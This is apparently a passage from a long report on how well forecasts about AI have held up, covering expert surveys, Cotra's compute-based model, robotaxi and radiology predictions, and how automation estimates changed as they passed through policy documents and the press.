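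The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. People in the occupations group first estimated dates for automating four specific jobs, from truck driver to AI researcher, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Their median estimate was 100 years for that job and 90 years for all jobs, which they were asked about next. They seem to have based the second estimate on the first, while the tasks group had no such example in mind.

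*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 survey, suggests other explanations for the gap between the dates for tasks and jobs. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned jobs, or may have estimated when workers would actually be replaced rather than when they could be. The surveys don't show which of these explanations are correct, so neither date should be quoted alone.

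Answers also depended on whether the survey asked for years or probabilities. Respondents who named years gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 40 years, while those who gave probabilities put that chance at 30%. For the task about the board game Go, the first group's median estimate was 8.5 years, but the second group gave it a 10% chance within ten years.

The difference between the two groups' answers affects any attempt to score the survey. The second group's median probabilities imply that about 13 of the 32 tasks would be feasible by mid-2026. The first group gave nine tasks at least a 90% chance by then and another 19 at least an even chance, which implies a minimum of about 18. If 18 tasks had become feasible, the first group would look well calibrated and the second too cautious, even though chance alone decided who got which question.

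### Scoring the tasks

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, which Levermore (2023) wrote for AI Impacts, was the first thorough check of the survey's forecasts. Levermore judged that laboratories had publicly achieved 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. Using only the answers of people who had named years, he estimated that the respondents had expected about 9.

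He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of

(probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.19, or 0.21 in another version of Levermore's post. Stretching or shrinking all their dates by a factor of 1.5 would have raised the score to about 0.26 or 0.27, so their overall timing was reasonable.

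But the score is little evidence that they knew which tasks AI would achieve. Someone who expected AI to achieve 9 of the 32 tasks and gave each the same 28% chance would have scored 0.216, almost as good. Levermore found that randomly swapping the forecasts between tasks worsened the score to 0.31, but that is a weak comparison because it keeps the confident forecasts and attaches them to the wrong tasks.

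By December 2026 the errors on individual tasks are much easier to see. The table covers ten of the 32.

| Task under the survey's conditions | Median forecast | Result by December 2026 | Arrival compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019, against professionals but outside the tournament | Less than a year early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not clearly shown at that speed | Probably over 4 years late |
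| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time, from video of the screen | 2022 | Not clearly shown | Over 4 years late, if still infeasible |
| Write simple algorithms in Python from a specification and examples | 2024 | 2021, with much more training data than the question suggests | About 3 years early |
| Assemble any LEGO set with ordinary robot hardware | 2024 | Not clearly shown | Probably 2 years late or more |
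| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020, on a standard set of 57 games | About 5 years early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 2022 | About 3 years early |
| Beat the best Go players after playing no more games than they have | 2034 | Not clearly shown | Not yet due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 | About 24 years early |
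| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals, and think of them too | 2059 | 2026 for the proofs | About 33 years early for the proofs |

In 2023, Levermore noticed that AI was ahead of the forecasts in writing and coding but behind them in games and robotics. The gap in mathematics has since become far larger than the others.

The Go forecast was about how efficiently a program could learn, not whether it could beat the best humans. DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, before the survey began. According to the note that respondents saw, AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games against itself, and Lee about 50,000 in his lifetime. To meet the condition, a program would have to win with about 2,000 times less practice than AlphaGo. Laboratories had little reason to attempt this once computers could beat every human player.

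StarCraft 2, a strategy game in which players command armies in real time, has a similar complication. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players in 2019, three years before the median date. Judged by headlines, that would count as a success for the forecast, but it does not meet the survey's wording. AlphaStar received a list of the visible units from the game software, not a video of the screen, and ranking in the top 0.2% is not the same as beating the very best players half the time.

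The survey question's wording also makes AI's progress in coding look less impressive. In the Python task, the system was supposed to get only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. OpenAI's Codex could write sorting programs in 2021, but it had learned from an enormous amount of public code that included many such programs. It could do what most readers would take the question to mean, but hardly under the conditions described.

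Respondents to the 2023 survey considered a harder coding task, building a payment-processing website from scratch, and gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do it by 2028. This forecast seems too cautious, or at best about right. By May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

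Physical tasks have taken longer than respondents expected. Robots have folded laundry in demonstrations for years, but the survey's task requires matching both the quality and the speed of a shop worker. The LEGO task covers any set, including those with hundreds of tiny parts. Respondents expected AI to manage both tasks within nine years and the Putnam competition in 34, but AI reached the Putnam milestone first.

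### The mathematics of 2026

The surveys' forecasts were most clearly wrong about mathematics. The Putnam, a contest for university students in North America, has known answers and a fixed marking scheme, so its scores leave little room for dispute. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human score was 90.

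Within a year, AI was also solving research problems in mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in September 2026 AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward each, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Computers have checked some of the year's AI proofs line by line, which leaves very little doubt that those proofs are correct.

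It is unclear whether this meets the 2016 description of mathematical research, which required a system to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also to come up with them. Hundreds of solved problems are enough for "routinely". But people had posed most of the famous problems long before, so solving them does not show that AI can choose a question worth asking. The forecast for proving theorems was about 33 years too late, and whether AI can also come up with publishable ones remains open.

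The 2023 survey asked a clearer question: when could AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, solve one without further human input? The aggregate forecast was 27 years, or 2050. Only one of the hundreds of solved problems has to be one that AI solved alone to meet that condition, and this took about three years.

Researchers' forecasts were no more accurate closer to the event. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve the same kind of problem, according to Todd. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Todd had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Many mathematicians would have agreed at the time, and this was a sensible reason for caution, but the gap closed in months.

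Expert opinion in 2025 was divided. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. If the September solution holds up, the two groups' Brier scores on this question would be 0.04 and 0.49. That would be fairly strong evidence that the first group understood the field better, but a single event can't prove the second group badly calibrated, since things with a 30% chance do happen.

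### How the dates moved

In the earliest of these surveys, experts gave nearer dates, but for a lower standard. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. According to AI Impacts, the median dates in surveys before its own fell between 2035 and 2050. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so their later date does not mean that researchers had become more pessimistic.

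From 2016 the questions stayed almost the same, which makes the later surveys comparable.

| Aggregate forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of machines beating humans at every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of every occupation being automatable | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

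In the six years to 2022, during which GPT-3 was released, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved by one year, and the date for every occupation moved 26 years later. Over the next 14 months, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and the two dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey reached researchers from six venues instead of two, but those from the original two gave answers very similar to the full sample's, so the wider sample does not explain the change.

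Between 2022 and 2023, forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was just one year. Respondents had changed their general outlook far more than their views on what AI would do next. If they had worked out the distant date from the nearer ones, the two would have moved together. The small shifts in the task forecasts don't fit the explanation that the change in outlook seems to suggest, which is that researchers ignore gradual evidence until something dramatic makes them catch up.

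Slow updating fits the mathematics forecasts best. The date for publishable theorems moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2045 in the 2023 survey, a move of 14 years in the right direction that still left it 19 years too late. The date for an unsolved problem went from 2050 in 2023 to about 2054 in the 2024 survey, away from the truth, less than two years before AI solved one. (The two figures may come from different ways of averaging, so the small shift itself means little, but there was clearly no rush to earlier dates.)

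In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents expected many of the milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. The 2019 survey used a looser definition of human-level AI, so its forecast date for human-level AI does not belong in the table.

The forecasts may also have been wrong because the questions described something other than what laboratories built. This accounts for much of the apparent delay in games, where the systems that made the news did not meet the questions' conditions. It cannot explain the errors in mathematics. The Putnam question had some of the clearest conditions in the survey, yet systems met them about 24 years earlier than forecast. If wording were the main problem, the clearest questions should have produced the smallest errors.

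The wording of the questions also doesn't explain the delay in robotics, because those questions set ordinary conditions that a customer would care about. More likely, respondents judged a task's difficulty by how hard it is for people. Folding a shirt, which nearly everyone can learn, would then seem much easier than doing well in the Putnam, which very few people can do.

### Cotra's compute-based model

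Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried a different method in 2020. Instead of asking people for a date, Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and when somebody could afford it. The estimates used biological comparisons, such as the computing power of the human brain, which gave the method its nickname, "Bio Anchors". In simplified form, transformative AI becomes affordable when

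spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms ≥ FLOP needed with 2020 methods.

Cotra was extremely uncertain how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so she used a wide probability distribution for it. The chance of transformative AI by a given year was roughly the probability that a developer could afford enough computation by then. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that the result was about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

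Two years later, Cotra had revised the probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The reasons for expecting it sooner included surprisingly fast progress, a lower bar for what would count as transformative, and a greater chance that training on short tasks would be enough. Possible regulation and the huge investment required were reasons to expect it later.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the revised median at 2040. It says that most of the model's disputed premises turned out right, but that its conclusion was 20 years too late. That judgment of the conclusion is premature because it compares one forecast with newer forecasts rather than with an outcome, and Cotra's median date of 2050 has not yet arrived.

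The individual inputs are easier to check. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. Halving every two and a half years means a 16-fold gain in a decade. Estimates for language models are closer to 10,000-fold, though part of that gain appears only at large scale. The size of the error is therefore uncertain, but correcting it could easily bring the median forward by many years.

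Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific criticisms of the model but defends it as a way to show which dates were plausible. He argues that its median of 2050 was never meant as an exact prediction. That is a fair defence, though it does not help a planner who has to choose a date.

The main advantage of Cotra's model over the surveys is that its assumptions are explicit. When Cotra changed the forecast, readers could see which assumptions had changed and dispute any of them. Grace and colleagues could report that the survey date had moved by 13 years, but they had no list of assumptions to compare.

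### What the results say about calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 50% chance happen about half the time, and 32 correlated tasks are a weak test of that. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, then n tasks carry about as much information as

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.3, the 32 tasks are worth about three. Language models alone brought forward essays, coding and question answering, so a correlation of that size is quite possible. The respondents' good overall score in early 2023 might therefore reflect one or two lucky guesses about the speed of deep learning.

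Whether a task has been achieved is also uncertain. Levermore required a public demonstration, but the survey question was only whether a leading laboratory could have done the task within a year. A task that no one has attempted can still be feasible, and Go with human amounts of practice might be an example. At the low end of Levermore's interval of 7 to 15 achieved tasks, the respondents look somewhat too optimistic, and at the high end they look clearly too cautious.

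The long-range forecasts can barely be tested yet. In 2016 the respondents gave machines a 10% chance of beating humans at every task by 2025. That did not happen, as a 10% forecast would suggest. The dates by which they gave machines a 50% chance are still decades away.

Forecasters' short-term accuracy may not help much in choosing between their predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found no statistically significant difference in how well they had forecast the year's progress. The two groups disagreed mainly about what that progress would lead to.

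No one can pick out the best forecasters from the 2016 survey and ask what they think now, because each person gave dates for only four tasks, too few to tell skill from luck, and the later surveys drew new samples. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which began in 2025, repeatedly surveys many of the same people, so it could build up individual records. Its median expert expects artificial general intelligence around 2050, if it arrives this century. The panel's definition leaves out physical work, so that date cannot simply be added to the series of forecasts that began in 2016.

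## Self-driving cars and radiology

By 2016, cars could drive themselves in demonstrations and neural networks could find some diseases in medical images. Technology executives and AI researchers inferred that drivers and radiologists would soon have much less work. These predictions, among the best known of those years, were about occupations, whereas surveys asked researchers when machines would be able to do a task.

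### Driving forecasts and their dates

Musk's forecast of over a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020 relied on a software update that would turn customers' cars into driverless taxis. Lyft co-founder John Zimmer wrote in 2016 that autonomous cars would provide most of the ride-hailing company's rides within five years. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced in 2018 that Jaguar would build up to 20,000 cars for its service in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day.

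Two projections from 2017 were for a later year, 2030. The think tank RethinkX expected fleets of self-driving electric cars to provide 95% of US passenger miles by then. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, estimated that driverless trucks could reduce the need for drivers in the United States and Europe by 50% to 70%.

| Claim | Due date | Outcome or position in late 2026 | Verdict |
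|---|---|---|---|
| Business Insider Intelligence: 10 million self-driving cars | 2020 | No fully self-driving car on sale in 2020 | Failed, unless driver assistance counts |
| Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | No Tesla robotaxi service until 2025 | Failed |
| Zimmer: most Lyft rides autonomous | 2021 | Only small pilots in 2021 | Failed |
| Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars | About 2022 | About 4,000 cars of all makes | Failed as a plan |
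| RethinkX: 95% of US passenger miles | 2030 | A tiny share | Not yet due |
| International Transport Forum: 50% to 70% fewer truck drivers needed | 2030 | More US truck drivers than in 2017 | Not yet due |

The first verdict depends on what counts as a self-driving car. Millions of cars in 2020 could steer, brake and accelerate while the driver watched the road. A loose count that included them would come much closer to 10 million, but few readers of the headline would have had those cars in mind.

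Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and wanted 8,000 by the end of the year, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). It had opened its service to the public in 14 cities by September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). More than half of the cars were in San Francisco and Los Angeles, judging by the Bloomberg figures in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). The best ride data come from California, where Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about 51,000 rides a day, or about a twentieth of the million daily trips in the 2018 plan.

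Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor safety. The Austin fleet did not appear to be running without supervision until August 2026, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. Hale (2026) reports in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that Tesla had registered that many of its two-seat Cybercabs in the state by late November, and that riders had spotted 518 of them. Tesla also uses Model Y cars as robotaxis, but it is still far from a million vehicles. For one week in October, Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin, while Waymo drove seven times as many as Tesla nationally, according to Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*.

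RethinkX's projection has four years left, but a rough calculation shows how much would have to change. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year in cars and light trucks. If each robotaxi drove 100,000 miles a year and never ran empty, providing 95% of those miles would take

0.95 × 3 trillion ÷ 100,000 ≈ 28 million robotaxis.

Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 robotaxis by the end of 2027, five times as many as 14 months earlier. If its fleet kept growing at that rate, it would have about 1.25 million at the end of 2030, under 5% of the number needed for RethinkX's forecast to come true. RethinkX tied its date to regulatory approval, which it expected up to ten years before that date, so its defenders could argue that approval came late and move the deadline.

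Driverless trucking is at an earlier stage. The company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck maker Paccar. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines an even chance of being able to drive trucks by 2027, which may turn out about right. The number of heavy-truck drivers in the United States has grown, from about 1.75 million in 2017 to just over 2 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Even a thousand driverless trucks, each doing the work of two or three people, would replace only about 0.1% of drivers, too few to show up in national statistics.

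### How well AI reads scans

In a 2016 forecast quoted by Data Skeptic, Hinton said deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Both periods have now passed.

The best evidence for AI comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI assessed the mammograms first, which cut radiologists' reading by 44%. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers without more false alarms, according to *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026). But radiologists still read the images, so the trial shows that they do better with AI than without it, which is a different claim from Hinton's.

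General-purpose models have improved quickly on harder and more varied cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested them on 50 difficult diagnoses. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that two months later, Gemini 3.0 Pro got more than half right, beating the trainees. In a second version of the test, with 200 cases, the most accurate model got almost as many right as the radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

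The second version also scored confidence. A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. For a hospital, how reliable a model's confidence is may matter more than accuracy alone. If a model gives right and wrong answers with equal confidence, a doctor has to check every answer, and the hospital saves little time. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may be smaller now.

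Training on hospital records also helps. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, trained a model called Neuro-VL on nearly a million brain-imaging studies. They tested how easily a misleading question could make a model report disease in a normal scan. GPT-5.4 avoided this mistake 88% of the time when the question was neutral, but only 51% of the time when the question assumed a disease in a particular place. Neuro-VL avoided it 97% of the time with the misleading question. However, many of the correct answers in the wider evaluation came from radiologists' reports. The results do not show that Neuro-VL reads scans better than radiologists, because a model cannot outscore the reports it is graded against.

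Hinton's forecast that AI would read images better than radiologists within five years was wrong. His ten-year version came much closer. AI now rivals radiologists on some tasks and improves their work on others, but no test described here shows it outperforming them across the full range of images.

### What happened to radiologists

By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had listed more than 900 AI devices for radiology. Most looked for a single finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a modest part of a day's work, according to an essay by Deena Mousa that Gans quotes. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota uses more than 250 AI models and has 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, as Radiology Business reports in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

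The wider job market looks similar. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open radiology posts in the United States in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa puts average income in 2025 at 48% above its 2015 level, a real increase of about 9% after consumer price inflation of about 36%. US training programmes also offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, a sign of confidence in the profession.

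If those programmes had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, the shortage would be much worse. Training often takes five or six years, so stopping an intake of about 1,000 a year from 2017 would have left the country with 4,000 to 5,000 fewer new radiologists by now.

### From ability to replacement

A car that copes with ordinary traffic can still fail in rare situations, and rare failures take a long time to measure. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The distance is about

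3 ÷ human deaths per mile.

At the US rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this comes to 275 million miles. Waymo has driven more than 200 million autonomous miles, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, but this took many years. Tesla passed its first million miles without an in-car monitor only around the start of September 2026, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so companies can gather evidence on them sooner. But Musk allowed only 20 months between his announcement and a million driverless cars, which left almost no time to gather either kind of evidence.

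One rare case could also end a service. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

Rare cases and the need to prove safety therefore seem to have caused most of the delay in self-driving cars. Tasks other than driving mattered less for taxis, because driving is most of the job. Robotaxi companies still need people to clean the cars and help them remotely, and Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. These costs reduce profits but have not stopped the service from growing.

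In radiology, rules about payment and responsibility have mattered more. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. This rule prevents software, however accurate, from replacing radiologists in a large part of the market. Mousa adds that developers need new approval when they retrain a model, and that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis. A faulty model could harm more patients than a careless radiologist, because it could repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

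Evidence from Europe may soon show how much these rules matter. In September 2026, Vara received certification for software that can report normal mammograms in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*). If European hospitals then need fewer radiologists for breast screening while American hospitals do not, that would be good evidence that the rules were a major obstacle.

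Rules are only part of the explanation, because radiologists do more than read images. Diagnosis takes about a third of their time, according to Gans. They also supervise examinations, advise other doctors and teach, and some perform procedures. If AI took over all the reading and the other work grew in step with the number of scans, a 50% increase in scans would keep the same number of radiologists busy. US caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, while the report-writing software that Quiroz-Gutierrez describes saves each radiologist close to an hour per shift.

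### Hinton's explanations

Hinton has explained the error in several ways. In May 2025 he said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Two months later he put the error at "about a factor of three" and partly blamed the medical profession's conservatism, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he added that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to people, and that he had not expected cheaper reading to lead to many more scans.

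The evidence supports the first of these reasons well, but the argument about cheaper scans is weaker. If reading accounts for a fifth of the cost of a scan and AI halves the reading time, the scan becomes only 10% cheaper, but the number of scans would have to double to give radiologists as much reading work as before. Few services have demand that responds so strongly to price.

Unmet demand is a better explanation. Britain has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, according to Royal College of Radiologists figures cited in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), published by a vendor of radiology AI. Existing radiologists would each have to do almost 50% more work to meet the need. Until their output rises that much, reading scans faster shortens waiting times without eliminating jobs.

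### Whether only the date was wrong

Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. The growth of robotaxis since 2024 somewhat supports the view that predictions like his were merely early. Waymo had about 700 cars in mid-2024, and its fleet doubled roughly every ten months from then until October 2026. In one week that month, it was adding nearly 250 square miles of service area in five cities (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). People who concluded from the missed deadlines of 2020 and 2021 that driverless taxis would never work were also wrong.

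At that rate of growth, Waymo would have a million cars in 2033, or in late 2030 at the faster pace it plans for 2027. A million robotaxis would have taken roughly seven to nine times as long as Musk predicted, and they would not be Teslas. Musk's forecast was mainly about the date. A customer who bought a Tesla in 2019 expecting it to earn fares the next year would not benefit from another company's fleet reaching a million in the 2030s.

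Hinton's revised forecast has a similar problem. Tripling his five years gives fifteen, which means 2031, but tripling his ten years gives thirty. When his interviewer suggested 2031, Hinton declined to commit to it. The prediction that AI will eventually read most scans is plausible, but without a date it doesn't help a medical school decide how many radiologists to train.

Gans draws a more reassuring lesson from radiology. He compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine and argues that, because a profession so exposed to AI is thriving, people in other jobs should be more confident that AI will not displace them. But for most of the past decade, radiologists used software that looked for one finding at a time. Systems that interpret a whole examination are only now arriving. Aidoc's First Read, which drafts complete reports from CT scans and chest X-rays, was still investigational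 in November 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Radiologists' jobs have survived the narrow tools, but that is only weak evidence of how the broader ones will affect them.

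## How the figures spread through policy documents

Governments had to decide whether to prepare for automation before they knew what would happen to drivers and radiologists, so many turned to published estimates. Frey and Osborne's was the best known. It received almost 12,000 citations in ten years, including some from the Bank of England, the World Bank and the US government, according to the New Statesman, a British magazine. As officials and journalists passed the estimate on, they changed its wording, its date and sometimes the number itself.

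### From 47% of American jobs to 15 million British ones

Frey and Osborne described 47% of US jobs as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". In November 2015 Andy Haldane, the Bank of England's chief economist, told Britain's Trades Union Congress that the Bank had applied their method to the UK. According to the text of his speech on the Bank for International Settlements website, up to 15 million British jobs and 80 million American ones were "at risk of automation". Haldane called this a "broad brush estimate" and warned that such projections might be "far too pessimistic".

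The Bank multiplied each occupation's probability of automation by the number of people in it and added up the results, whereas the 2013 study had counted only the jobs above a 0.7 cut-off. Under the Bank's method, even the safest occupations added to the total. Haldane said that roughly a third of British jobs were at high risk, a third at medium risk and a third at low risk. If the average probabilities in these groups were 0.85, 0.5 and 0.1, the Bank's method would give 48% of all jobs, although only a third were at high risk. The Bank's US figure of 80 million is about 58% of the 138 million jobs in the 2013 study, which had put 47% at high risk.

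The same exercise therefore produced two British figures. Most newspapers used the 15 million figure, just under half of all jobs, but a 2020 New Statesman article credits the Bank with 35%, close to the third of jobs classed as high-risk.

Haldane named Frey and Osborne in the speech, but the press release, the Bank of England's *Labour's Share* (2015), mentions only "the Bank's own calculations". Chu's *Robots put 15 million UK jobs at risk, warns Bank of England* (2015) also attributes the figure to the Bank's calculations. The figure had begun to look like the Bank's independent finding, although it was adapted from an Oxford working paper.

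A year later Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, cited Haldane in a speech in Liverpool. According to the Bank's text, Carney said that up to 15 million current jobs "could be automated over time". He added that every technological revolution "mercilessly destroys jobs and livelihoods" well before new ones emerge, so listeners had some reason to think he meant that the 15 million jobs could be lost.

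Many writers described jobs that could be automated as jobs that could be lost. Central Banking's *Haldane charts impact of automation on UK economy* warned of "15 million people replaced by robots". Skinner's blog post *We are the Robots* (2015) presented the estimate as a Bank forecast that half of all jobs "could be lost to robots". After Carney's speech, Uttley (2016) used "automated" in the headline, *Up to 15m British jobs could eventually be automated, Carney warns*, but wrote in the article that the jobs "could be lost". Business Insider's *Every technological revolution mercilessly destroys jobs well before the new ones emerge* kept Carney's verb. The Daily Mail's headline was "Robots to steal 15M of your jobs", as quoted in Full Fact's *Robots and the future of your job* (2016), a fact-check that traced the number back to the American study.

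Counting Chu's and Carney's, six of the seven retellings of Haldane's number kept "could" or "at risk", and only the Daily Mail presented the outcome as certain. But four of the seven changed the possible outcome from machines being able to do a job to people losing it. Seven examples are too few to give a rate for the press as a whole. They do suggest that checking whether a writer kept "could" is not enough, because the more important change was often in the verb that followed.

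The study's time frame became vaguer in Britain and firmer elsewhere. In Britain, the original "perhaps a decade or two" became the next few decades in Haldane's speech, "several decades" in the press release and "over time" in Carney's speech. PwC, however, summarised the study as putting 47% of jobs at high risk "by around 2030". Even *Behind those headlines*, by two of the study's main critics, Coelli and Borland (2019), gave the period as "the next ten or so years".

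### A percentage for every occupation

In 2015 the BBC published a more personal version of the figures, an online tool called "Will a robot take your job?" that Frey and Osborne helped to develop. It had 1.3 million views on its first day and 2 million within a week, according to the University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*. Oxford submitted this document to a national assessment of research, so it had a reason to emphasise the study's influence.

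In his speech, Haldane quoted the tool, which gave accountants a 95% chance of automation, hairdressers 33% and economists 15%. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reprints the original American scores, which were 94%, 11% and 43% respectively. The British figure was therefore three times the American one for hairdressers and about a third of it for economists.

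The British and American scores for cutting hair differed, even though machines were no better at it in Britain than in the United States. The most likely explanation is that British statistics group occupations differently, so each British score combines several American ones. Someone using the tool to choose a career saw only one percentage, which could change this much without any new evidence about technology.

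### The World Bank's adjustment for low wages

The World Bank extended Frey and Osborne's analysis to developing countries. Its *World Development Report 2016* describes two thirds of jobs there as susceptible to automation "from a technological standpoint", but adds that lower wages and slower adoption moderate the effects. A chart gives each country's raw share and a share adjusted for slow adoption. Brookings' *Jobs and Automation* (2017), a graphic about Africa, includes both the raw and adjusted shares.

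Jim Yong Kim, then the World Bank's president, used only the raw shares in an October 2016 speech, *The World Bank Group's Mission to End Extreme Poverty* (Kim, 2016). He said that research based on World Bank data had "predicted" that automation threatened 69% of jobs in India, 77% in China and 85% in Ethiopia, but added "If this is true". A post on the World Bank's blog was more careful, saying that automation "could threaten up to an estimated" 69% of jobs in India. Kim repeated the point at a conference in May 2017, and Business Insider's *The head of the World Bank is pushing a terrifying prediction* said that two thirds of jobs in the developing world "may be lost".

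Leaving out the adjustment distorted the claim more than any change of verb did. A machine that costs $5,000 a year and does one person's work saves money where that person earns $30,000 a year, but not where they earn $1,000. Kim's highest figure was for Ethiopia, where low wages give employers little reason to buy such a machine.

### "Could" and "will" at PwC

PwC worded its GDP estimate inconsistently before anyone outside the firm had quoted it. In the summary of its technical report, PwC wrote that AI "could" make world GDP up to 14% higher in 2030. In a table in the same report comparing its work with that of other firms, it wrote that GDP "will be 14% higher" and that AI "will specifically enhance" China's GDP by 26.1%. The table changes Accenture's claim in the same way. Purdy and Daugherty had estimated that AI could double growth rates, but PwC wrote that growth rates "will be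 doubled by 2035". A civil servant who used this table as a quick guide to the research would have mistaken two estimates of potential for forecasts.

PwC published its news release months before the technical report. Until the report came out, anyone quoting the $15.7 trillion figure had no access to the sensitivity tests or most of the method.

Readers can also easily lose track of the baseline. PwC's 14% applies to the economy projected for 2030. Someone who applied it to the smaller economy of 2016 would get $10.5 trillion, a third less than PwC's figure.

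### McKinsey's research under a United Nations cover

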